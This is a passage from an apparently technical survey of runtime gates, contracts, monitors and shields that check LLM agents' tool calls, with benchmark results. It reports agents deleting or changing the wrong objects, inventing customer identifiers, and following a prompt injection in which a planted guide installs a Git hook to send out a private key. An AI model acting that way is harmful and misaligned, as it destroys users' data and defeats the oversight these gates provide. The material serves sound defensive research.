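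Invariants and governance rules are either hard, meaning that one violation breaches the contract, or soft, meaning that the agent may break them briefly. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, Bhardwaj defines compliance by probability. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if, given the preconditions, both of these hold:

- With probability at least p, the agent obeys every hard rule at every step.
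- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that it obeys falls below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

The benefit of recovery shows up in a short calculation. If the agent complies at each step with probability q, independently of the other steps, it complies throughout the session with probability qᵀ. For q = 0.99 and T = 100, that is only 0.366. Now suppose that recovery repairs a violation with probability r. The chance of an unrepaired violation at any one step is (1 − q)(1 − r), so the chance of getting through the session without one is at least

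1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With r = 0.95, this probability is 0.95. But for an irreversible action r is 0, so the probability falls back to 0.366. To get through 100 such steps with probability 0.99, the agent would need a q of about 0.9999, or one violation in 10,000 steps.

Bhardwaj tested the contracts on seven models acting as financial advisers, with 60 six-turn sessions per model. In half of the sessions, the model received the rules and a monitor enforced them, prompting it to revise its reply after a soft violation. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judged whether each reply complied. Average compliance with hard rules was 97.3% with the contract and 96.1% without it. The difference was statistically significant for two of the seven models.

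The soft rules gave a stranger result, with 6.15 violations per session under the contract and 0.10 without it. Bhardwaj argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed. This is hard to accept because, by Bhardwaj's own account, the same evaluator later checked the sessions without a contract and found almost no violations. Either the models broke more soft rules when they could see the rules, or the live and later evaluations were not equivalent. Either way, the figures do not show that the contract improved compliance with the soft rules.

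ContrAgent, which Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, describe, avoids a judge model. It uses assume-guarantee contracts, which engineers developed for physical systems with many components. A contract has an assumption A about the agent's environment and a guarantee G that the agent must keep while A holds. Both are formulas in a version of temporal logic for finite traces. Their basic statements are ones that a program can read off a tool call or its result, such as "the agent calls the refund tool" or "the amount is at most $42". After each event, the contract has one of three values:

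| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption has failed, and no later event can repair it |
| FAIL | The assumption has not failed for good, but the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair |
| ACTIVE | Neither of these has happened, although the agent may still have a duty to carry out |

If the limit is $42 and the agent proposes a $50 refund, the contract becomes FAIL and the gate blocks the call before it runs. If the contract guarantees that a confirmation eventually follows every refund, it stays ACTIVE after the refund and becomes FAIL only if the session ends without a confirmation.

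The preconditions for deleting a volume v fit this form well, since a contract can forbid the deletion until a tool result has shown that no production service uses v. The postcondition fits less well. A contract can require the agent to list the remaining volumes right after the deletion, but by then v and anything deleted with it are gone. Xiao and colleagues point out that withholding a tool's result from the agent does not undo what the tool did.

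*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related system whose rules can query a tool's live state as well as the trace. Even these rules cannot refer to the output of the call the agent is about to make, so anything they test before an action is in effect a precondition.

ContrAgent's results are strong where written procedures exist. SOPBench simulates customer service in seven settings, such as a bank and a library, and each task has explicit rules. Xiao and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on it with four kinds of supervision:

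| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Xiao and colleagues also replayed the contracts on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from other models, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. Giving the monitor perfect information about whether the main action had succeeded raised this only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining quarter to coverage, meaning the contracts lacked the conditions needed to catch those runs. The gap is large given that the benchmark supplies its rules in writing.

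For the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, one study kept only the 37 policy rules that a program can check from tool names, arguments and the order of calls. It left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database. A frame condition, which states what an action must leave unchanged, usually depends on such facts.

### Contracts for tasks nobody foresaw

These contracts need an author who knows the tool or the procedure. *Sapien* (2026) argues that fixed rules suit single-purpose agents but not general-purpose ones, whose appropriate actions vary with each request. It proposes having a language model write a new policy from each user's prompt instead. *Environment Steering* (2026) similarly used a model to generate a rule from a request to summarise one patient's recent visit. The rule was that the answer must not refer to other patients, which resembles a frame condition that the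 user did not have to state.

*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) also derives conditions from the request. A language model translates the request into a goal in Prolog, a logic programming language. A second model call expands the goal into an ordered plan of tool calls, each with a precondition and a postcondition. When the agent proposes a call, a Prolog program compares it with the plan and approves it, adds a confirmation step, sends it back for revision or rejects it.

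Their running example shows how a condition can get lost between the goal and the plan. The request is "Transfer $500 to Alice if my balance exceeds $1000." The translated goal includes the threshold of 1,000. In the plan, the agent first checks the balance, which has the postcondition `balance_known(B)`, and then transfers the money, which has the precondition `balance_known(B)`. So the agent must know the balance before the transfer, but the balance no longer has to exceed $1,000. With $600 in the account, the call would meet its precondition, and only the confirmation step could stop the transfer.

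RefineAct's postconditions are also weaker than the name suggests, because the verifier records a step's postcondition as a fact once it approves the step, without examining the result. This enforces the order of the plan but does not test whether any step worked. If the agent fails to produce an acceptable call after three attempts, the default is also wrong for irreversible actions, because the agent may go ahead with the last call anyway, unless that call is its final answer.

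Even so, the share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39% when Batole and colleagues ran the 144 tasks of ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the tools. Average helpfulness rose from 1.0 to 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 3. The failure rate stayed higher for finance tasks (47%) and for smart-home and robot tasks (48%), which include many of the actions that are hardest to reverse. Some of the improvement may come from a better model, because the planning step used OpenAI's o1 and the paper is inconsistent about whether the agent itself ran on o1 or on the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

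Ordinary programming provides more direct measurements of generated postconditions. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, collected 420 functions from 121 open-source Python and Java projects and asked five models to write postconditions for them. They count a set of postconditions as correct if the original code never violates it during testing. They count a correct set as complete if every one of the function's deliberately broken versions, about 24 on average, violates it. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java functions. For most of the models, fewer than half of the correct sets were complete.

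These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But their task was easier than an agent's, because they could work from a function's code, its description or both, whereas an agent calling another company's service usually has only the documentation. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports a similar weakness from earlier work on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects, where model-written postconditions caught one bug in eight. The typical failure here is a condition that is correct but incomplete, such as a volume contract that includes Q1 but omits Q2.

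The request may not contain enough information for a contract. Ji and colleagues rewrote each of their 69 tasks in 32 ways, varying how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely the user identified the object, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. They ran five combinations of agent and model, using Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, with confirmation prompts turned off.

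In between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it crossed at least one boundary by changing the wrong object or doing something broader or more destructive than the task required. Agents changed the wrong object mainly because the object was vaguely specified. They were barely less willing to act when the wording pointed to a shared or production system.

A model writing a contract for "delete the old test volume" faces the same ambiguity, because it has to decide which volume the user means before it can fill in v. If it wrongly picks a colleague's test volume that has a good backup, the deletion still satisfies all four clauses.

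### When the contract is wrong

The main objection to generated contracts is that a gate with the wrong contract will certify the wrong action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that enforcement systems offer strong guarantees only if the policy is correct, and that a model typically translates natural language into the policy without anyone validating the result. Batole and colleagues concede that their verifier enforces the specification, not the user's actual goal. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, list translating informal intent into checkable form as an open problem. A wrong contract could even be worse than none if people stop examining actions that a formal checker has approved.

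Imperfect conditions can still help. *Environment Steering* acknowledges that its generated policies may be too strict, too permissive or missing, but reports that they improved both safety and usefulness on its benchmarks. RefineAct's results also support this. These findings make a reasonable case for using generated contracts as an extra layer of protection, but not for letting an agent delete data because a generated contract passed.

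Another approach is to check the generated policy itself. *VeriGuard* (2025) derives a policy program, preconditions and postconditions from a request, and requires the program to satisfy those conditions. This catches programming errors, but it can miss a misreading of the request that affects both the program and the conditions. *AutoCedar* (2026) generates access rules in Cedar, a policy language, and returns the errors the verifier finds to the model. Of 100 tasks, single attempts passed 84 or 85, attempts with the verifier's ordinary feedback passed 94, and attempts with its full feedback passed all 100. However, the verifier used verification plans and reference policies that existed before the comparison began. The experiment shows that a model can meet a precise specification, but an unforeseen task doesn't have one.

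People can also review the contracts. To allow this, Xiao and colleagues translate each generated formula back into plain language. People inspected the contract libraries before the experiments, but the contracts still missed a quarter of the unsafe runs. Review probably works better for wrong clauses than for missing ones, since a missing clause gives the reviewer nothing to read.

The broken programs in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark suggest a way to look for missing clauses. Before using the volume contract, an engineer could test it on simulated bad outcomes, such as a call that deletes v and a second volume, or one that deletes v and its backup. Q1 alone accepts both. Q2 rejects the first but accepts the second if the backup is stored outside the volumes, which would reveal the gap. The method finds only the gaps somebody thinks to simulate, but it takes little work, and the engineer can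 keep every past accident as a test.

It also helps to divide the writing of the contract between a person and a model. Most clauses in the volume contract don't depend on the user's request, because no task should cause a production service to lose its data. Someone who knows the hosting service can write those clauses once for each dangerous tool. There are fewer such tools than the variety of tasks suggests, and only about a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are irreversible. A model can then add clauses for the particular request, and the gate lets the call through only if both sets hold. A mistake in the model's clauses can block a legitimate deletion or fail to add protection, but it can't remove the protection that the fixed clauses provide. The fixed clauses can't determine which of two test volumes the user meant, so when a request fits both, the agent has to ask.

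## Checking the condition before the action becomes final

Even with a complete contract, a gate has to check the postcondition before the result exists. It must either work backwards from the postcondition to a condition on the present state, predict the result, or hold the effect back while it checks.

### Working backwards from the result

In 1975 Edsger Dijkstra defined a function that turns a postcondition into a condition on the state before the action. For an action a and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition

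wp(a, Q)

is true in exactly those states from which a is certain to finish with Q true. It is "weakest" because it excludes no starting state that would have led to the right result. Any other precondition that guarantees Q must imply it.

When an action simply assigns new values, the calculation is a substitution. Wherever Q mentions a value after the action, the engineer writes the formula that produces that value. Suppose a transfer takes $500 from an account, and the postcondition is that the balance is not negative. The new balance is the old one minus 500, so

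wp(transfer, balance ≥ 0) = (balance − 500 ≥ 0) = (balance ≥ 500)

For two actions in a row, the calculation starts from the last one:

wp(a; b, Q) = wp(a, wp(b, Q))

Two such transfers therefore need a balance of at least $1,000. If the account holds $600, a gate that checks them one at a time would allow the first and block the second, which may be worse than blocking both.

Deleting a volume works the same way, provided that somebody has written down what the call does. Let V be the set of volumes and B the set of backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, so the call has two effects:

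V′ = V without v

B′ = B without the backups stored on v

Substituting these into three things the owner wants gives three tests on the current state. As before, h(v) is the hash of v's contents before the call.

| Wanted after the deletion | What it requires now | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| v is not in V′ | Nothing, since the call always removes v | Pass |
| Every production service's volume is in V′ | Every production service has a volume, and none of them uses v | Fail |
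| Some backup in B′ restores to h(v) | Some backup stored outside v restores to h(v) | Fail, as far as Crane could see |

A gate that ran these tests would have stopped the request while the database was still intact. Railway's off-site copy might have satisfied the last test, but customers couldn't see it.

The two failed tests are essentially P1 and P2, which an engineer had to think of for the volume contract. Here they follow from the postcondition and the description of the call, which is the main attraction of the method.

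Working backwards can't reveal a side effect that the description omits. If the engineer leaves out the effect on B, the last test becomes "some backup restores to h(v)". A current backup on v itself passes that test, so the gate approves a deletion that destroys the backup. The frame condition, which requires other volumes to stay the same, gives even less protection. The description mentions no change to those volumes, so the condition reduces to "true" and the gate has nothing to check.

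Live services add a further difficulty because the same call may succeed, time out or stop halfway. Dijkstra's definition of a weakest precondition requires the postcondition Q to hold after every possible outcome. Liu and colleagues also write a weakest precondition for tool calls, but their formula requires only that at least one possible result satisfies the conditions. It also refers to the tool's actual output, so nobody can evaluate it fully without running the tool. Before a call, their system can test only the supplied precondition.

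### Rules that approximate the calculation

For practical gates, someone usually skips the calculation, works out by hand what must be true before a call, and writes it as a test on the call's arguments, the current state, or both.

The easiest check to run uses only a call's arguments. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) present *AEGIS*, a gate that extracts all the text from the arguments, compares it with 22 known attack patterns, applies the operator's policies, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a test set they assembled and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls, all six of which were database queries containing "or". It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A check like this can detect calls that look destructive, but the arguments of a call that deletes a storage volume don't show whether a production service uses that volume.

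Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for rules that can also refer to the agent's situation. Each rule has three main parts:

- The *trigger* is an event, such as the agent being about to transfer money.
- The *check* is a list of conditions, such as "the recipient is not a family member". The rule applies only if all of them are true.
- The *enforcement* is what happens next. The system can stop the agent, ask the user, run a prepared action, or have the model reconsider.

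One of their rules stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto anything that is not on a list of objects that may get wet. The rule covered 96 risky test scenarios. It is close to a weakest precondition. If pouring wets the target, and the postcondition is that no liquid damages anything, the target must be something that can safely get wet.

Wang and colleagues report that handwritten rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code runs and every hazardous household task. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so these figures are weak evidence of how well such rules would handle risks that nobody has described. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 caught 87% of risky code. Some of them protected only the files named in the examples,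 and one banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Gates that read a database can come closer to the real condition. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a short program that changes nothing and calls no model:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

They tested four such gates in the airline setting of τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark, where tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the airline's policy forbids. One gate blocks a cancellation if the fare, timing, insurance or a flight already taken rules it out. The others cover baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records the agent has not read. These checks matter because 78% of the failures by an agent running GPT-4o-mini left the database in the wrong state without an error message.

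With the gates, that agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A larger repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. For GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test ran only once, so the gain is less certain.

A gate that only blocks actions can still help an agent finish its task, because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A forbidden write often damages that state permanently, while a rejection leaves it intact and gives the agent a reason to try something else. In one task, the user lies to get a cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while those without solved it at most once in 16, because the gate's decision was based on the booking record, not the user's story.

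Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate. It blocked 161 calls, and an audit found that every block was correct, compared with only two of the baggage gate's 42. When Reddy and colleagues removed the gates one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. They also wrote the gates from the same policy that the tasks test, so a fairer trial would use tasks they had not seen.

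If one of these gates crashes, the call goes through. That is tolerable on a benchmark, but before an irreversible action such as deleting a database, a crashed gate should block the call. A separate gate also isn't always the best place for the check. In the benchmark's retail setting, the tools already refuse forbidden calls, and adding gates brought no improvement. A hosting company could likewise build P1 into its own deletion command, so that the command refuses to delete a volume that a production service uses.

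### Predicting the result

The second route is to test the postcondition on a forecast of the new state. The easiest forecast to get is a dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it. The command `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, and Terraform, a program for managing cloud resources, prints a plan before it changes anything. A gate can compare the list from `git clean -n` with the frame condition and reject the call if any file is outside the permitted folder. But a preview shows only the effects that its programmers chose to include. Terraform's plan for deleting the PocketOS disk would not have included the trouble with Stripe's billing.

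Running the call on a copy shows what it changes. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs every call in an isolated container and records the changes to the files. In its example, two tools both look plausible for the job, but one moves some files and updates a log, while the other deletes a shared cache. A gate could use the same kind of record to test a frame condition before the real call. However, the container has no network connection, so a request to a hosting company would fail there, and the test would not show how the request affects the company's volumes.

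Copies also take time and memory. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that if returning to an earlier state means saving files and restarting a tool, agents either try fewer alternatives or use a lot of resources on each one. It proposes copying the running session instead. This reduces the resources needed for rehearsal, but only for programs inside the sandbox.

For outside services, the usual substitute is a mock, which imitates the service's replies. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a model practises with mock tools and mock data before it writes the program that will run for real. The model's instructions include a warning that the mock tools behave differently from the real ones. This difference matters because if a mock leaves out a side effect, the gate's check will miss it, just as it would if the description of the call were incomplete.

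A language model can serve as a learned world model, which requires no copy or mock. It reads the situation and the proposed action, then describes what will probably happen. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps. *SafePred* (2026) covers agents that operate computers and also tries to predict delayed harm, such as when cleaning up log files leaves a later audit with nothing to examine.

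Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general approach on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. In one arrangement, the agent could consult a world model or ignore it. In another, a gate used the model's predictions to send risky actions back for revision. The table compares agents without predictions to agents that had to pass the gate. Workflow scores run from 0 to 100.

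| Model | Workflow safety | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made the digital workflows safer for all four models, but it helped only one of them complete more household tasks safely. With the gate, the models also processed 6.3 times as much text on the workflows and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks.

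Zhao and colleagues then examined the world model's predictions. Because most actions are harmless, the model could have high overall accuracy and still miss many of the dangerous cases. If 95 actions in 100 are safe, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate but detects none of the five dangerous ones. The world model was also worse at predicting later steps than the next one, which is a serious problem when the harm is delayed.

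Some of the safety gains survived when the researchers deliberately corrupted the predictions. Having to reconsider an action may account for part of the benefit, regardless of the forecast's content. When the researchers first checked predictions in a sandbox, so that the forecast for each action was right, the agents still broke rules later in the task.

Leaving the choice to the agent doesn't work well either. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) finds that agents make poor use of the option to simulate an irreversible step, such as breaking down a door or crawling into an air vent, before taking it. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model when doing so was optional.

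A strict contract is hard to check against a forecast written in words, even a good one. Q2 compares the hashes of every other volume before and after the call, but a forecast such as "other volumes should be unaffected" contains no hashes.

### Holding the effect back

The third route lets the agent carry on while its effects wait. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, built a system of this kind to defend against prompt injection. It works as follows:

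1. The agent runs in a small virtual machine whose only exits are a working folder, a network connection and a terminal. A tool call, a shell command and a script that the agent wrote all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file operation or network request.
2. The operator's policy sorts each effect. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source and the destination may receive the data. It defers everything else.
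3. Deferred file changes go to a copy that only the agent sees. Deferred outgoing requests wait at the network boundary, and the agent continues on a stand-in reply.
4. Later effects that build on a deferred one wait with it.
5. Before any of them becomes visible outside, a second language model reads the user's task and the trace, then releases or refuses each one. The system discards refused effects and tells the agent about them.

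Deferring an action gives evidence time to appear. In the paper's main example, a setup guide from an attacker tells the agent to install a Git hook, a script that runs at every commit. Many legitimate guides do the same, so the write alone doesn't show whether the hook is harmful, and the policy defers the write. When the agent later makes a commit, the hook runs and tries to send out the user's private key, which the policy blocks. With that attempt in the trace, the second model discards the hook. A gate that had to allow or block the original write would have had much less evidence. Deferring actions also lets a monitor enforce some rules that it couldn't enforce by blocking alone.

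Some requests can't be delayed in this way. If the agent fetches a web page, it needs the contents to decide what to do next. The monitor can't substitute a made-up page, because everything the agent did afterwards would be based on it. The server supplies the real page only after it receives the request, and by then any private data in the request's address has already been sent. The monitor must therefore decide whether to allow the request before sending it, using only the evidence it has at that point.

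Hempel and colleagues measured how often attackers got their way and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed. On AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the results were:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |
| KAIROS, refusing everything the policy would defer | About the same as KAIROS | 42.7% |

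The policy provides nearly all of the security here, since refusing every uncertain effect stopped about as many attacks as the full system did. Deferral and the second model keep the agent useful. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the second model wrongly refused only one of the rest.

Open-ended tasks were harder. On AgentDyn, a benchmark where the legitimate actions can't be listed in advance, attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. During attacks, however, its completion rate for user tasks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, but those that continued past two or more kept only 62%. Each stand-in reply is a guess that later steps may depend on. For example, an agent that receives a stand-in reply to a booking request has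 no booking number to put in the confirmation email.

An attacker who could rewrite the injections over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. Most of the successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

These results have large limitations. The benchmarks simulate their tools, so the researchers used an adapter to turn each simulated call into an event for the monitor. The attack figures therefore reflect the policy and the second model, but not the virtual machine. The agents ran on older or smaller models, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The researchers ran each configuration only once.

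Holding an effect is different from checking its result. A staged file change produces a real new state, so a program could test a postcondition on the copy, including the frame condition that every other file is unchanged. A waiting request produces no new state to test. A monitor like this could have held the PocketOS deletion, because such a request needs only a report of success. But the volume would have stayed unchanged on Railway's servers, and holding the request would have revealed nothing more about what the deletion would do. Only Railway could stage the deletion itself, as it now does for 48 hours. KAIROS also has no postconditions. Its second model judges whether the user's task justifies an effect, not whether the result will be acceptable.

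### When the state changes after the check

Suppose a gate confirms that no production service uses volume v. A second later, an engineer attaches a production service to v, and then the deletion goes through. The service's database is lost even though the check was correct when it ran. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and all three routes are vulnerable to it. Holding the action can increase the risk, because a longer wait gives the state more time to change. AEGIS, for example, gives a human reviewer up to five minutes to decide.

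Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that involve at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relies on data that an earlier call read and that could have changed in between. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes follow-up work that found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, since a web page can change after the agent plans a click and before it clicks.

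Lilienthal and Hong shortened the gap by fusing two calls into a single tool, so that the model does not run between them. This cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The fused tool, a rewritten prompt, and a monitor for risky pairs of calls together reduced the share of runs containing the flaw from 12% to 8%. The shorter gap helps against accidents and slow attackers, but 0.08 seconds is still plenty of time for another program to attach a service.

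A lock closes the gap by stopping everyone else from changing v, or attaching anything to it, until the deletion finishes. Only the hosting company can enforce this. The lock needs a time limit, because otherwise an agent that crashed would leave v locked. If the limit runs out before the deletion request arrives, the gap opens again.

A conditional write avoids long locks by sending the condition along with the action. Many web services give each record a version tag. The client sends back the tag it read, and the server checks the tag and makes the change in one indivisible step, rejecting the request if the tag no longer matches. A gate could then request "delete v if its record is still at version 7". This protects only against changes that alter the tag, so the condition has to cover every fact the gate relied on. For example, if attaching a service updates the service's record but not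 the volume's, the tag will still match and the deletion will go ahead.

File editing is a simple example of the same idea. An agent can say "replace lines 40 to 52", or it can quote the old text and ask the editor to replace it. The quoted text works as a condition, because the edit applies only if that text is still there. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) compared these formats on 640 edits to Python files. After a shift of one line, edits by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text never changed the wrong place, even when both the indentation and the line positions were altered. They applied successfully in only 17.6% of the disturbed cases, but the agent could see the failures and try again.

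The guarantee also depended on refusing ambiguous matches. When the editor took the first match instead, 2% of the exact edits went to the wrong place. Looser matching, which accepts similar text, was fairly safe for single edits but went wrong 39% of the time when an edit had several parts.

Email servers don't support this kind of condition. A gate can check the recipient and attachment just before sending, but it can't make delivery depend on whether the facts in the message are still true.

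### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Stopping a bad action does not complete the user's task. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) highlight an experiment in which a safety check caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed under 5% of their tasks correctly without breaking a rule. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes and conclude that blocking individual actions isn't enough, though they give the finding their lowest certainty rating.

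The original study supports a narrower conclusion. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In the strictest arrangement, the same model also acted as a verifier, which read the policy and could reject each proposed action. After three rejections in a row, the system let the action through. The table compares this arrangement with an agent that had no verifier.

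| Model and setting | All completed tasks, without → with verifier | Safely completed tasks, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe completion was just as rare without the verifier, so blocking can't explain why it was below 5%. If anything, the verifier helped slightly. Its clear drawback was the extra computation, since the agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

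The 94% figure comes from one model, GPT-OSS-20B, on retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the other results. In that setting, 20.9% of tasks ended in an unsafe success with the verifier, compared with 21.2% without it. A verifier that stopped 94% of unsafe calls should have lowered that rate more. The rule about three rejections explains little of the discrepancy, because it took effect in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

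Invented identifiers are a more likely explanation. In one retail task, the user was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the simulated shop accepted it. Sah and colleagues found made-up or unsupported identifiers in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. A verifier that only reads text may easily miss them. Sah and colleagues propose a program that checks whether each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. A gate can test this precondition exactly.

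The John Doe case also doesn't fit the survey's explanation, because that agent had no verifier and nothing had blocked it. Both models were already poor at these tasks, and rejections didn't usually cause failures in tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Among the runs with a verifier, 21.3% of those with no rejections or tool errors succeeded, compared with 18.7% of those with rejections but no tool errors.

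Agents sometimes get stuck after a rejection. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts. But their overall results show that an exact gate can raise the success rate. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) found no measurable loss in success from a tool-layer rule that blocked any write made before a required verification step. None of 467 writes broke the rule, compared with 4.3% without the gate, and the success rate was 0.490 with the gate and 0.462 without it. Another design, which limited what the agent could do in each phase of the task, allowed 4.4% of writes too early and reduced the success rate to 0.200.

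## Shields from safe reinforcement learning

A call can pass every check on its immediate result and still make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose a company requires that its production database never go more than 24 hours without a backup, and making a backup takes 30 hours. An agent asks to delete the only backup before making a new one. Right after the deletion, the company is still within the rule, but the agent can no longer produce a new backup before the 24 hours run out.

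A shield is a gate that catches cases like this. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment, and it blocks every action after which no later choices could guarantee that the rule is kept. Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 to enforce rules on reactive systems, which are programs that continually respond to their surroundings. Reinforcement learning researchers then adopted the idea because agents would otherwise try harmful actions during training. For a call that does immediate damage, such as the PocketOS deletion, a shield's test is much the same as checking the weakest precondition. Looking further ahead helps only when the damage comes later or builds up over several calls.

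### Turning a rule into a game

The standard construction comes from Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their running example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The construction has four steps:

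1. A program translates the rule from temporal logic into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time. This one keeps track of how long the valve has had its present setting, and it enters an error state if the controller breaks the rule.
2. An engineer describes the environment with a second automaton, called the abstraction. It leaves out whatever doesn't matter for the rule, such as the heater's energy use, and keeps the range of water levels that can follow each valve setting.
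3. A program combines the two automata into a game, which has 602 states for the tank. At each turn the environment picks an observation, such as the new water level, and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it breaks the rule.
4. A program solves the game by finding the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does.

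The last step works by elimination. Let W₀ be all the states in which the rule still holds, and let δ(g, l, a) be the state that follows state g after observation l and action a. Then

Wᵢ₊₁ = {g in Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) in Wᵢ}

Each round removes the states from which the environment can force the game out of the set. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region W. The shield allows an action a exactly when δ(g, l, a) is in W.

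For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, which would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99, but one at 94 to the limit of 100. A rule that checked only the level one second after the call would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow a second later.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in the abstraction, the environment could then force a violation. Handwritten rules rarely have such a guarantee, and some in earlier tests blocked many harmless calls.

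### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit several actions in order of preference, and the post-posed shield runs the first safe one.

Post-posed shields are easier to add to an existing agent because they require no change to how it chooses actions. But replacing an action is awkward with tool calls. If an agent asks to delete a volume, for example, no other call is an obvious replacement. The natural substitute is to do nothing, which is fine when the agent has asked for a deletion but not when a tank is about to run dry.

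The designer also has to decide how an agent in training should learn from an action that the shield replaced. The designer can penalise the agent for the unsafe choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent's final policy may well still include unsafe choices. The shield has to stay on after training either way, because even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop proposing unsafe actions.

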